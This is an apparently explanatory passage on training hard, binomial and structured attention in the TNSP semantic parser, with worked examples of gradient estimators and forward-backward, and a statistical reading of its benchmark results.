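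With this baseline, TNSP still computes soft attention for every relation and entity during training, in addition to the prediction from the sampled word, so hard attention saves no computation at this stage. The extra computation is small for questions of a dozen words, but Deng and colleagues note that the method may fail where an input is too long for soft attention. In their experiments on translation and on questions about images, they found that they needed a good baseline to train the system adequately.

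Reinforcement learning for large language models now uses baselines in much the same way, except that each random choice is a whole response. Many methods draw a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and use their average reward as the baseline. That average includes each response's own reward, so the baseline is not independent of the response, as it should be. Han and Hu (2026) show in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that, in the simplest setting, this only multiplies the expected gradient by $(G-1)/G$, which a higher learning rate can offset.

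With a single sample, the reward minus the group average is always zero. TNSP would therefore have to draw more words to use a group average as its baseline, and soft attention provides a baseline without them. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) similarly criticises group baselines for needing several responses to every prompt at each training step.

Han and Hu also identify a case where the proof fails. Developers often train a language model on responses sampled with slightly different probabilities from the model's own. They correct for this by weighting each response, and they often cap the weights to limit the variance. With capped weights, the baseline's contribution may not average out to zero. TNSP avoids this problem because it samples from the same attention weights that it trains.

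### How Xu and colleagues stabilised training

For image captions, Xu and colleagues used a simpler baseline, a moving average of earlier rewards. After each batch of training examples, they multiplied the old baseline by 0.9 and added 0.1 times the new reward, which was a log-probability. If the baseline is −1.5 and the next reward is −0.5, the new baseline is −1.4.

A moving average needs no extra prediction, but it doesn't account for how hard each example is. Suppose a token is so easy that the predictor gives it a probability of 0.9 whichever word the parser selects. The reward of −0.11 is well above a moving average of −1.5, so training reinforces the word the parser happened to select. The token would also be easy to predict with soft attention, so the baseline in TNSP would be close to the reward and the change would be small.

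Xu and colleagues added two further measures, one of which was to include the entropy of the attention weights in the objective. Entropy measures how spread out the weights are. It is zero when one option has all the weight and greatest when all the weights are equal. For three words, the maximum is 1.10, and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 1.03. Rewarding entropy discourages the network from settling on one location before it has tried the others.

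For each image, they also switched to soft attention with a probability of one half. The hard attention model that did well on captions had therefore trained partly on averages. For TNSP, Cheng and colleagues describe only the baseline, not these two measures.

### The straight-through estimator

REINFORCE trains the attention layer using only how good the sampled word was. It does not use the predictor's derivatives to estimate whether another word would have been better, but the straight-through estimator does. This estimator samples a word as usual to make the prediction, then computes the gradient as if the sampling step had output the attention weights unchanged. It could replace REINFORCE for training the attention layer without changing the objective $L$.

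Bengio and colleagues, who credit the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, call the estimator "clearly" biased. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) showed in *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* that the bias arises because the estimator approximates the error at the other options by extending a straight line from the sampled option, using the slope of the error there. This approximation is exact if the error is a linear function of the input, but can be poor if the error curves.

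A simple example shows how far off the straight-through estimate can be. Suppose two words have the single numbers 0 and 1 as their vectors, and the error is the square of the number the predictor receives. If the second word has probability $p$, the average error is also $p$, so its derivative with respect to $p$ is 1. The slope of the square is 0 at the first word and 2 at the second, so the straight-through estimate is $2p$ on average. This is correct when $p$ is 0.5, but it is 1.8 times the true value when $p$ is 0.9 and one fifth of it when $p$ is 0.1.

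Liu and colleagues' method, ReinMax, in effect averages the slopes at both ends. Here that gives $(0 + 2)/2 = 1$, the correct answer for every $p$. However, its gradients are noisier than those of straight-through. In *Beyond ReinMax*, Wang and Bui (2026) trained a small image model with discrete internal codes and measured a gradient standard deviation of 7.4 for ReinMax, compared with 2.7 for straight-through. Their two variants replace the noisiest part of ReinMax with steadier estimates. Both performed better than ReinMax in their experiments but had somewhat more bias.

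Bias does not always harm the result. On a handwritten-digit task, Bengio and colleagues used random binary units to switch parts of a network on and off. The test error was 1.39% with the biased straight-through estimate and 1.89% with the unbiased REINFORCE estimate. The network was of a different kind from TNSP, and the comparison did not involve attention.

### The Gumbel-softmax estimator

Another way around the problem is to make the draw itself smooth. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, start from a known trick for sampling. For each word, draw a random number $r_i$ between 0 and 1, compute the noise $g_i = -\log(-\log r_i)$, and add it to $\log \alpha_i$. The word with the highest total is an exact sample from the attention weights. Choosing the maximum still has no useful derivative, so Jang and colleagues replace it with a softmax:

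$$z_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log \alpha_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log \alpha_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

The constant $\tau$ is the temperature. The network then passes on $\sum_i z_i b_i$, and backpropagation can run through the whole calculation because the noise does not depend on the parameters.

With the weights from the example and invented noise values of 0.2, 1.0 and −0.3, the second word has the highest total. At a temperature of 1, the result blends the three words in shares of 0.39, 0.52 and 0.09. At 0.1, the shares are 0.05, 0.95 and almost 0, which is close to selecting the second word alone.

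A low temperature imitates real sampling well but makes the gradients very noisy, while a high temperature steadies the gradients but changes the problem, because the predictor then receives blends of the options. *The Concrete Distribution* (2016), which independently introduced the same technique, states that the gradients are unbiased for the smoothed objective but biased for the original one.

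For an interpretable parser, the blends are a drawback because the predictor again learns from a mixture of words. Jang and colleagues offer a version that predicts from the single word with the highest total and uses the smooth formula only for the gradient. This preserves the hard choice, but *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), a paper on image generation, proves that the method's bias does not disappear even when the probabilities are concentrated on one option. Passing on the average vector, as soft attention does, causes a smaller error that depends on how far the vectors spread around their average.

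Jang and colleagues compared the estimators on two handwritten-digit tasks that involve categorical choices. The table gives the loss on each task, where lower is better. MuProp is a form of REINFORCE with a baseline that depends on the input.

| Estimator | Completing a digit | Modelling whole digits |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 73.1 | 110.6 |
| MuProp | 63.0 | 107.0 |
| Straight-through | 61.8 | 110.9 |
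| Gumbel-softmax | 59.0 | 101.5 |
| Gumbel-softmax with a hard choice | 59.7 | 107.8 |

Gumbel-softmax did best on both tasks, but much of its lead over REINFORCE disappears once REINFORCE has a good baseline. Among the methods that keep a hard choice, MuProp was slightly ahead on one task and behind on the other.

To find a better compromise, Gourevitch and colleagues replace the Gumbel noise with a short diffusion process, which starts from random noise and moves it in several steps towards one of the options. The attention weights determine each step exactly, so the process needs no training. With one step it reduces to the straight-through estimator, and with more it matched or improved on earlier gradient-based estimators in their tests.

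Deng and colleagues made the most relevant comparison for TNSP, testing two of these estimators on attention in German-to-English translation. During training, a helper network that can see the correct translation proposes which word to select. REINFORCE with a soft attention baseline reached a perplexity of 6.17, and Gumbel-softmax reached 6.51. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the correct words, so lower is better. They also found Gumbel-softmax sensitive to temperature, a setting that REINFORCE does not have.

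## What if a logical token depends on a phrase?

Hard attention selects one word for each relation or entity, but many relations correspond to several words. In the running example, `InfluentialTeensByYear` matches the phrase "Most Influential Teens in the year", so a parser that selects only "Influential" shows the reader only part of the phrase. The vector for "Influential" also contains information about neighbouring words, but the reader cannot tell which of those words mattered.

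Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and test two alternatives. Binomial hard attention can select several words at once, and structured attention encourages the parser to attend to runs of adjacent words.

### Binomial hard attention

Binomial hard attention makes a separate decision about each word. It uses the same score $u_i$ as soft attention, but turns it into a probability with the logistic function instead of softmax:

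$$p(A_i = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-u_i)}$$

Here $A_i$ is 1 if the parser selects word $i$ and 0 otherwise. The probabilities do not have to add up to one, so several words can have a high probability. The parser can select every word above a threshold, such as 0.5, and then predict from the plain average of the selected vectors:

$$\bar{b} = \frac{\sum_i A_i\, b_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

If the three words in "Teens in year", a phrase shortened from the question, had scores of 1, −0.5 and 1, their probabilities would be 0.73, 0.38 and 0.73. With a threshold of 0.5, the parser would select "Teens" and "year" but not "in".

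The weakness of this selection method is that it makes each decision independently of the others. The independent generator of Lei and colleagues works similarly, but they added penalties for long and scattered selections. Cheng and colleagues describe no such penalties for TNSP, so only the quality of the predictions keeps the parser from selecting too much.

The parser can also select no words, which leaves the average undefined because it is zero divided by zero. With a threshold of 0.5, this happens whenever every score is negative. Subtracting 2 from all three scores in the example would not change the softmax weights, which depend only on differences between scores, but it would lower the logistic probabilities to 0.27, 0.08 and 0.27. TNSP also uses these scores in a softmax to choose its operations, and that part of the training does not keep them at a suitable level for the threshold.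 The paper gives no rule for an empty selection, but a program could use the word with the highest score.

The choice remains non-differentiable when the parser selects several words, so training still needs REINFORCE and random sampling. If the parser draws a yes or no for each word, the probability of selecting exactly "Teens" and "year" is 0.73 × 0.62 × 0.73, or 0.33. The running example has 14 words, so there are 16,384 possible selections, compared with 14 when the parser samples a single word. In the TNSP experiments, binomial hard attention did not consistently improve accuracy over one-word hard attention.

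### Structured attention

Structured attention lets the decision to select a word depend on whether the previous word is selected. *Structured Attention Networks* (Kim, Denton and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a replacement for the softmax in an attention layer. TNSP uses a linear-chain conditional random field, a model that gives a probability to every complete sequence of labels, with 1 for a selected word and 0 for an unselected one.

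The model in TNSP has three features for each word:

- The state feature, $u_i A_i$, is the word's score if the word is selected.
- The transition feature, $A_{i-1} A_i$, is 1 if the word and the one before it are both selected.
- The context-dependent transition feature, $u_i A_{i-1} A_i$, is the word's score if both are selected.

All three are zero otherwise. Training learns a weight for each feature, here called $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, and each word contributes the factor

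$$\phi_i(A_{i-1}, A_i) = \exp\big(w_1 u_i A_i + w_2 A_{i-1} A_i + w_3 u_i A_{i-1} A_i\big)$$

with $A_0 = 0$ before the first word. The probability of a whole labelling is the product of its factors, divided by the total $Z$ over all possible labellings:

$$p(A_1, \ldots, A_n) = \frac{1}{Z} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i(A_{i-1}, A_i)$$

A positive $w_2$ rewards the model for selecting neighbours together. The formula doesn't guarantee that $w_2$ is positive, so the model has to learn the preference for phrases in training.

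The third feature makes the reward for continuing a phrase depend on the next word. With a positive $w_3$, a phrase is more likely to continue if the next word has a high score and to stop if it has a low one. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, found that similar flexibility helped a model track the locations of objects through short stories. Accuracy was 67.4% with fixed transition scores and 98.1% when the scores also depended on the current sentence.

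### The forward-backward algorithm for three words

Suppose $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ and $w_3 = 0$. Selecting all of "Teens in year" gives a product of exp(1 − 0.5 + 1 + 2) = 33.1, where the 2 comes from the two pairs of selected neighbours. Leaving out "in" gives exp(1 + 1) = 7.4. The products for all eight labellings sum to 56.5, so these two labellings have probabilities of 0.59 and 0.13.

The parser needs one number per word, the marginal probability that the word is selected. For "in", this is the sum of the probabilities of the four labellings that select it. Listing every labelling quickly becomes impractical as questions get longer, but the forward-backward algorithm computes the same sums by reusing partial totals. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives the calculation in a general form, which applies here as follows.

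The forward pass computes $\beta_i(a)$, the total for all ways of labelling the words up to $i$ that give word $i$ the label $a$. It starts with $\beta_1(a) = \phi_1(0, a)$ and continues with

$$\beta_i(a) = \sum_{a' \in \{0,1\}} \beta_{i-1}(a')\, \phi_i(a', a)$$

The backward pass computes $\gamma_i(a)$, the total for the words after $i$. It starts at the last word with $\gamma_n(a) = 1$ and works towards the first:

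$$\gamma_i(a) = \sum_{a' \in \{0,1\}} \phi_{i+1}(a, a')\, \gamma_{i+1}(a')$$

The overall total is $Z = \beta_n(0) + \beta_n(1)$, and the marginal probability of word $i$ is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\beta_i(1)\, \gamma_i(1)}{Z}$$

| Word | $\beta_i(0)$ | $\beta_i(1)$ | $\gamma_i(0)$ | $\gamma_i(1)$ | Marginal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teens | 1.00 | 2.72 | 8.81 | 17.55 | 0.84 |
| in | 3.72 | 5.09 | 3.72 | 8.39 | 0.76 |
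| year | 8.81 | 47.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

For "in", the calculation is 5.09 × 8.39 / 56.5 = 0.76. Binomial hard attention gave the same word a probability of 0.38, and the difference comes from the word's two high-scoring neighbours.

TNSP multiplies each word vector by its marginal probability and adds up the results. The three probabilities in the example add up to 2.44 rather than 1, so this sum is not a true average, and its size depends on how many words are likely to be selected. Kim and colleagues found in their translation experiments that marginal probabilities used this way quickly saturated, so they stabilised training by rescaling the weights to a fixed total of 2.

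### The missing normalisation

Cheng and colleagues omit the division by $Z$ in their step-by-step summary of the algorithm and set $\alpha_i$ to $\beta_i(1)\gamma_i(1)$. In the example, this would give 47.7, 42.7 and 47.7, which are not probabilities, and the vector passed to the predictor would be 56.5 times too large. Their definition of the model includes the division, as does the algorithm of Kim and colleagues, so the mistake is probably in the summary and not in the parser.

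The summary needs two other corrections. It multiplies by the features themselves instead of the exponential of their weighted sum. All three features are zero for an unselected word, so this would rule out every labelling with an unselected word. It also starts the forward pass at 1 for both labels of the first word, which ignores that word's score. Even with the other errors corrected, this would lower the probability for "Teens" from 0.84 to 0.67.

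### Training by backpropagation

The forward-backward algorithm uses only smooth operations, so backpropagation can train the scores and the three feature weights without sampling or a baseline. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* also explains that the marginal probabilities are the derivatives of $\log Z$, so a program can run the forward pass alone and obtain them by automatic differentiation. In the example, raising the score of "in" by 0.01 raises $\log Z$ by about 0.0076, which is 0.76 times the change.

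Kim and colleagues tested whether this extra structure helps in Japanese-to-English translation. They compared softmax attention, separate logistic weights without a threshold, and structured attention. When the input was individual Japanese characters, the BLEU scores were 12.6, 13.1 and 14.6 respectively. Structured attention's advantage makes sense because an English word often corresponds to several adjacent characters.

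When the input was already divided into words, the scores were 14.1, 13.8 and 14.3, and Kim and colleagues consider the gain from structure unlikely to be statistically significant. TNSP also reads whole words, so this comparison is more relevant to it than the first. TNSP's accuracy was similar with structured and soft attention.

### Reading off a phrase with Viterbi

Marginal probabilities describe each word separately. To show a reader one selection, Cheng and colleagues use the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most probable complete labelling. It resembles the forward pass but keeps the larger of the two terms at each step instead of adding them:

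$$\delta_i(a) = \max_{a' \in \{0,1\}} \delta_{i-1}(a')\, \phi_i(a', a)$$

It starts with the same values as the forward pass, and at each step it records which previous label gave the maximum. In the example, $\delta_3(0)$ is 4.5 and $\delta_3(1)$ is 33.1, so the best labelling selects "year". Following the records back from "year" selects "in" and then "Teens", which gives the phrase "Teens in year".

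Selecting every word with a marginal probability above 0.5 gives the same answer here, but not always. Suppose the empty selection has a probability of 0.4, and four selections that all contain the middle word have 0.15 each. The middle word's marginal probability is 0.6, yet the Viterbi algorithm returns the empty selection.

### How much slower is structured attention?

Cheng and colleagues give the running time of structured attention as $O(2n^2)$ for a question of $n$ words, compared with $O(n)$ for soft attention. By the standard analysis, structured attention is also linear in $n$. *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* (2010) gives the time for forward-backward as $O(TM^2)$, where $T$ is the sequence length and $M$ is the number of labels, and Liu gives an equivalent formula. With two labels, the algorithm considers only four pairs of previous and current labels at each word.

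For the 14 words of the running example, each pass therefore takes about $4 \times 14 = 56$ products, whereas $2n^2$ would be 392. Cheng and colleagues may have swapped $T$ and $M$, since setting $T = 2$ and $M = n$ in the standard formula gives $2n^2$.

They could still be right that structured attention is much slower in practice. Kim and colleagues found it about five times slower to train than softmax attention in their translation experiments, although both take linear time. One likely reason is that a graphics processor can compute the softmax scores for all words at once, while the forward pass has to process the words one at a time. TNSP also has to repeat the calculation for every relation and entity.

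The products can also become too small for a computer to represent, so programs usually store their logarithms. Gradients can be negative, and negative numbers have no real logarithm, so Kim and colleagues stored the signs separately and optimised the backward calculation by hand.

*Torch-Struct* (2020), a later library for models of this kind, can speed up some of this computation by combining the steps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the question's length, so a 14-word question needs about four.

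*Streaming Structured Inference with Flash-SemiCRF* (2026) shows how poorly operation counts predict actual times. The paper's speech model, which labels whole segments, in theory requires 30 times as much work as an ordinary chain, but it took only 6.5 times as long per pass through the training data (175 seconds versus 27). With Torch-Struct's sequential method, the same segment model took 4,430 seconds.

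### A readable phrase from a weighted sum

Structured attention gives the reader a phrase and avoids the difficulties of training through a random choice. However, the prediction again depends on all the words, so the main attraction of hard attention is lost. TNSP uses the Viterbi phrase only for display. "Teens in year" has a probability of 0.59, and the other seven labellings also affect the weights that the predictor uses. In a full question, words outside the phrase would have small but nonzero weights.

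Kim and colleagues found that selecting supporting sentences more accurately does not necessarily produce better answers. They used a chain model to choose the sentences in a short story that support an answer. Its most probable sequence matched the correct one 53.7% of the time, compared with 39.6% for a network with ordinary attention. However, the two models answered almost the same share of questions correctly (81.0% and 81.4%). On many tasks, a model needed only the first or last supporting sentence to answer.

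It is possible to attend to a phrase without including every other word. Niculae and Blondel (2017), in *A Regularized Framework for Sparse and Structured Neural Attention*, proposed fusedmax, which chooses the weights $y$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_i (y_i - u_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |y_{i+1} - y_i|$$

among all non-negative weights that add up to one. (They also allow the scores to be rescaled first.) The second term penalises differences between neighbours, much like the penalty for gaps that Lei and colleagues used. Fusedmax tends to give adjacent words exactly equal weights and can give other words exactly zero, and backpropagation can still train it.

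The table compares the weights for the three example words:

| Method | Teens | in | year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft attention | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Binomial hard attention, threshold 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Structured attention | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Fusedmax, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

If the word "daughter" came before these three with a score of −3, fusedmax would give it a weight of exactly zero and leave the others at one third each. Niculae and Blondel report that their methods performed at least as well as softmax in translation, summarisation and textual entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). They did not test semantic parsing, and TNSP has no version with fusedmax.

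## How much accuracy did hard attention cost?

Hard attention scored lower than soft attention in all eight comparisons that Cheng and colleagues (2019) made with the parser TNSP, but never by more than 1.5 points. They made two comparisons on each of four datasets, one with the parser building logical forms top-down and one with it building them bottom-up.

### The four datasets

| Dataset | Size | Test questions | What the parser learns from |
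|---|---|---|---|
| GEOQUERY | 880 | 280 | Questions with logical forms |
| WEBQUESTIONS | 5,810 | 2,032 | Questions with answers |
| GRAPHQUESTIONS | 5,166 | 2,608 | Questions with answers |
| SPADES | 93,319 | 9,309 | Sentences with one entity removed |

GEOQUERY contains questions about US geography, such as "What is the longest river in Ohio?". Each comes with its logical form, so the parser can learn every operation and token directly. This kind of training, which researchers call full supervision, is the most effective, but it needs annotators who know the formal language, which makes it expensive for anything larger than a small database.

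The other three datasets use Freebase. WEBQUESTIONS consists of questions that people asked on the web, and most are simple. According to *Bidirectional Attentive Memory Networks for Question Answering over Knowledge Bases* (2019), a single Freebase relation is enough to answer about 85% of the questions.

Su, Sun and colleagues built GRAPHQUESTIONS (*On Generating Characteristic-rich Question Sets for QA Evaluation*, 2016) by generating queries automatically from Freebase and discarding the redundant and very unusual ones. Crowd workers then reworded the remaining 500 queries as questions. All the wordings of a query are in the same half of the data, so a parser cannot answer test questions by recognising queries from training. The questions cover 596 relations and include harder types, such as "how many firefighters does the new york city fire department have". Logical forms exist for this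 dataset, but Cheng and colleagues trained TNSP only on the answers.

Bisk, Reddy and colleagues (2016) created the SPADES questions in *Evaluating Induced CCG Parsers on Grounded Semantic Parsing* by taking sentences from the web and removing one entity at random from each. In "Google acquired ___ which was founded in Palo Alto", the missing entity is Nest. To find it, a parser has to query Freebase for companies that meet both conditions. This is distant supervision, because a program can produce the questions and answers from existing text without annotators.

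### Learning from answers alone

When a training question comes with only its answer, TNSP has to find suitable logical forms. It generates candidates with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial logical forms at each step. The training program executes the candidates against Freebase and raises the probability of those that return the correct answer. If none do, the question contributes nothing to training.

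Some candidate logical forms return the correct answer for the wrong reason. *Weakly-supervised Neural Semantic Parsing with a Generative Ranker* (Cheng and Lapata, 2018) gives the example "which baseball teams were coached by dave eiland". The basic parser preferred a logical form that looked up the teams in Eiland's batting statistics.

For the Freebase datasets, TNSP, like SCANNER, uses a ranker to select one candidate to execute, so the final score depends on both the parser and the ranker. On GRAPHQUESTIONS, the version with soft attention and top-down order had at least one candidate with the correct answer for 47.6% of the test questions, but its final score was 17.3. Counting questions were especially difficult. The system answered 3.2% of them correctly, although 42.1% had a candidate with the correct answer.

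### Accuracy and average F1

Accuracy on GEOQUERY is the percentage of questions for which the parser produces the correct logical form. A logical form written differently from the correct one counts as wrong, even if it returns the same answer.

On the three Freebase datasets, the measure is average F1, which compares the returned answers with the correct ones. Precision $P$ is the share of returned answers that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of correct answers that the parser returns. For each question,

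$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

and the F1 is zero if no returned answer is correct. The reported score is the mean over all questions, multiplied by 100.

Suppose the question is "Who are Barack Obama's daughters?" and the parser returns only Malia. Precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. If it returns Malia, Sasha and Michelle, precision is 0.67, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. An average F1 of 50 therefore does not mean that half of the answers are completely right, and a point of F1 is not the same as a point of accuracy.

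Crowd workers supplied the reference answers in WEBQUESTIONS, and Su and colleagues cite a finding that only 66% of them are completely correct. The errors affect every version of the parser, but they add noise to small differences between versions.

### The results

The table gives accuracy for GEOQUERY and average F1 for the other datasets.

| Attention | Order | GEOQUERY | WEBQUESTIONS | GRAPHQUESTIONS | SPADES |
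|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | Top-down | 86.8 | 50.1 | 17.3 | 32.4 |
| Structured | Top-down | 87.1 | 49.8 | 17.1 | 32.1 |
| Hard | Top-down | 85.3 | 49.4 | 16.2 | 31.5 |
| Binomial hard | Top-down | 85.5 | 48.7 | 16.4 | 29.8 |
| Soft | Bottom-up | 86.1 | 49.6 | 16.9 | 32.1 |
| Structured | Bottom-up | 86.8 | 49.5 | 17.1 | 31.4 |
| Hard | Bottom-up | 85.3 | 48.4 | 16.8 | 30.7 |
| Binomial hard | Bottom-up | 85.3 | 48.7 | 16.5 | 30.4 |

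In top-down order, switching from soft to hard attention lowered scores by 1.5 points on GEOQUERY, 0.7 on WEBQUESTIONS, 1.1 on GRAPHQUESTIONS and 0.9 on SPADES. In bottom-up order, the drops on the same datasets were 0.8, 1.2, 0.1 and 1.4 points, respectively. The eight drops average about one point.

How much a loss matters can depend on the starting score. On GEOQUERY, the error rate rises from 13.2% to 14.7% in top-down order, which means about 11% more errors. On GRAPHQUESTIONS, the 1.1-point loss is about 6% of an already very low score.

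### Could the differences be chance?

The largest gap, 1.5 points on GEOQUERY, amounts to only about four questions. Cheng and colleagues report in the SCANNER paper that the test set has 280 examples, so each is worth 0.36 points.

A lead of four questions is too small to rule out chance. Suppose the two versions differed on exactly four questions and soft attention was right on all of them. If each difference were equally likely to favour either version, the chance that all four would favour the same one is $2 \times (1/2)^4$, or one in eight. Researchers usually look for a probability below one in twenty. If the versions differed on more questions, with soft attention still ahead by four, a lead of that size would be even more likely by chance.

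SPADES is a better test because it is much larger, with 9,309 test questions. The top-down gap of 0.9 points there is equivalent to about 84 questions going from fully right to fully wrong. The standard error of each score (the typical error from testing on a limited sample) is at most about 0.5 points. The standard error of the difference between two scores would be about 0.7 points if the versions had answered separate sets of questions, and it is probably smaller here because they answered the same ones. The bottom-up gap of 1.4 points is twice 0.7, and the top-down gap is about 1.3 times 0.7.

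The GRAPHQUESTIONS test set measures accuracy less precisely than 2,608 independent questions would. Its 2,608 questions are rewordings of only about 250 queries, and a parser that fails on one wording will often fail on the others.

These calculations don't account for randomness in training. A network's score can change with its random starting values, and hard attention adds random draws of its own. Cheng and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor significance tests, but another of their experiments gives a rough idea of the variation. Using soft attention and top-down order, they added ten different amounts of SPADES data to the training set for GRAPHQUESTIONS, and the scores ranged from 17.3 to 18.0 with no steady trend. If much of that variation is noise, the bottom-up gap of 0.1 on GRAPHQUESTIONS is too small to be meaningful, while the top-down gap of 1.1 is harder to dismiss.

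The consistency of the results is better evidence than any single gap. If the two types of attention were equally good and the eight comparisons were independent, soft attention would score higher in all eight only once in 256 times. But the two orders share the same data and most of the same network, so it is safer to count each dataset once, which gives a chance of one in 16. Hard attention probably did reduce TNSP's scores, by roughly a point, but the experiments cannot establish the exact size of the drop on any one dataset.

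Generation order had effects of a similar size. With soft attention, top-down order was better on all four datasets, by 0.3 to 0.7 points. With hard attention, it was better by 1.0 points on WEBQUESTIONS and 0.8 on SPADES, equal on GEOQUERY, and worse by 0.6 on GRAPHQUESTIONS. Cheng and colleagues describe the benefit of top-down order as marginal, and the loss from hard attention was only slightly larger.

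### Comparison with simpler systems

Hard attention did not make TNSP worse than an ordinary neural parser. Cheng and colleagues compared it with a sequence-to-sequence baseline with attention, similar to Dong and Lapata's parser. (This baseline is a system for comparison and has nothing to do with the baseline in REINFORCE.)

| System | WEBQUESTIONS | GRAPHQUESTIONS | SPADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-to-sequence | 48.3 | 16.2 | 28.6 |
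| TNSP, hard attention, top-down | 49.4 | 16.2 | 31.5 |
| TNSP, soft attention, top-down | 50.1 | 17.3 | 32.4 |

With hard attention, TNSP keeps most of its lead over the baseline on SPADES, a little more than half on WEBQUESTIONS, and none on GRAPHQUESTIONS. GEOQUERY has no such baseline, but Dong and Lapata's sequence-based parser scored 84.6 there, answering two fewer questions correctly than TNSP with hard attention.

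On SPADES, a much simpler system scored about as well as TNSP with hard attention. Bisk and colleagues trained a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order and uses the words in the sentence to guess the relation between the blank and each of the other entities. It scored 31.4, just below top-down hard attention and above the bottom-up version. (Cheng and colleagues list this result as a rule-based system.) Top-down soft attention beat the classifier by a full point, so switching to hard attention removed nearly all of TNSP's advantage over it in that order.

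The measures differ slightly, though. Bisk and colleagues judged only the first entity that the query returned, scoring it right or wrong. If a query returns three entities and one is correct, its F1 is 0.5, but under their rule the result depends on which entity comes first.

The closest competitor on GRAPHQUESTIONS was *Universal Semantic Parsing* (Reddy, Täckström and colleagues, 2017), which converted the output of a syntactic parser into logical forms. It scored 17.6, which is 0.3 points above TNSP with soft attention and 1.4 points above TNSP with hard attention, when both versions of TNSP used top-down order.

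TNSP did not have the highest scores at the time. Cheng and colleagues list results from other systems of up to 91.1 on GEOQUERY, 53.3 on WEBQUESTIONS and 20.4 on GRAPHQUESTIONS, though some of these systems used additional resources or could not produce logical forms. Other changes to a parser could also affect accuracy much more than the choice of attention. Cheng and Lapata raised the SPADES score of a similar parser with soft attention from 32.4 to 37.6 by adding a lexicon and a model that checks whether a logical form matches the wording of the question.

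### Did selecting several words recover the loss?

Binomial hard attention, which can select a whole phrase, scored higher than one-word hard attention in three of the eight comparisons, lower in four and the same in one. Its largest gain was 0.3 points. Its largest loss was 1.7 points, from 31.5 to 29.8, on SPADES in top-down order. It scored below soft attention in all eight comparisons.

The small top-down gain on GEOQUERY, from 85.3% to 85.5%, may not be real, because it is less than one question out of 280. No whole number of correct logical forms out of 280 gives 85.5% (239 gives 85.4% and 240 gives 85.7%), so the figure could be an average over several runs or a misprint.

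Structured attention scored higher than both kinds of hard attention in every comparison. On GEOQUERY it also scored higher than soft attention, by 0.3 points in top-down order and 0.7 in bottom-up order, which amounts to one and two questions. On the Freebase datasets, it scored 0.1 to 0.7 points lower than soft attention in five of six comparisons and 0.2 points higher in the other. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the weaker supervision may explain the lower scores, but with gaps this small, the two methods may have been equally good.

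### SCANNER's scores

SCANNER also selects single words, and Cheng and colleagues tested it on the same datasets. It scored 86.7 on GEOQUERY, 49.4 on WEBQUESTIONS, 17.02 on GRAPHQUESTIONS and 31.5 on SPADES. These scores are 0.1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 points lower than those of TNSP with soft attention and top-down order. The two GEOQUERY scores may be the same result, since 243 correct logical forms out of 280 is 86.79%, which becomes 86.7 or 86.8 depending on whether it is rounded down or to the nearest tenth.

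This result is not good evidence that selecting words barely lowers accuracy, because the two parsers differ in too many other ways. SCANNER builds a tree of words first and translates each word without using the stack vector. Its LSTMs have 100 numbers in each state instead of 150 and are trained with a different algorithm, Adam. The rankers and the methods for finding entities in the question also use different features. When several logical forms return the correct answer, SCANNER trains on one of them at random, while TNSP trains on all of them.

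Cheng and Lapata nevertheless credit soft attention for their parser's lead over SCANNER. On GRAPHQUESTIONS that lead was 17.30 to 17.02, and any of the other differences between the parsers could account for a gap of that size. Top-down TNSP with hard attention scores the same as SCANNER on WEBQUESTIONS and SPADES, but 1.4 points lower on GEOQUERY. That difference is almost as large as the gain from soft attention over hard attention within TNSP.

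## What causes the loss of accuracy?

Cheng and colleagues attribute soft attention's higher scores to its differentiability, which lets backpropagation train every part of it. Structured attention, which is also differentiable, scored higher than hard attention too. The explanation is reasonable, but it covers two separate problems with how they trained hard attention. They estimated its gradients from one random sample, which makes training noisy, and they maximised a lower bound on the marginal likelihood instead of the marginal likelihood.

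A third possible cause is that the vector of one word contains too little information to predict the right token. Better training could fix noise or a poor bound, but it could not fix this problem. The parser could regain the lost accuracy only by using more than one word, which would mean giving up the one-word explanation.

TNSP's scores are not enough to tell these causes apart. Binomial hard attention can select several words but did not recover the lost accuracy, which is weak evidence against the one-word restriction as a cause. But its random selection also makes it harder to train, which could have cancelled out any gain from the extra words. The best evidence comes from translation, where researchers have changed one of these factors at a time.

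### Translation without sampling noise

Deng and colleagues compared several ways of training attention on German-to-English translation. Their translator resembles TNSP. A bidirectional LSTM encodes the German sentence, the state of a second LSTM determines the attention weights, and the predictor combines that state with the selected word vector. The versions have the same architecture and number of parameters, apart from a helper network that variational attention uses only in training.

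For each objective, a program can either sum over all the German words or estimate the sum from one sample. Sampled hard attention used soft attention as its baseline, as TNSP does. At test time, all versions that treat the choice of word as random computed the full sum, so sampling then cannot explain the differences.

| Training method | Calculation in training | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
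| Soft attention | One prediction from the average | 7.17 | 32.77 |
| Exact marginal likelihood | Full sum | 6.34 | 33.29 |
| Hard attention | Full sum | 7.37 | 31.40 |
| Hard attention | One sample | 7.38 | 31.00 |
| Variational attention | Full sum | 6.08 | 33.68 |
| Variational attention | One sample | 6.17 | 33.30 |

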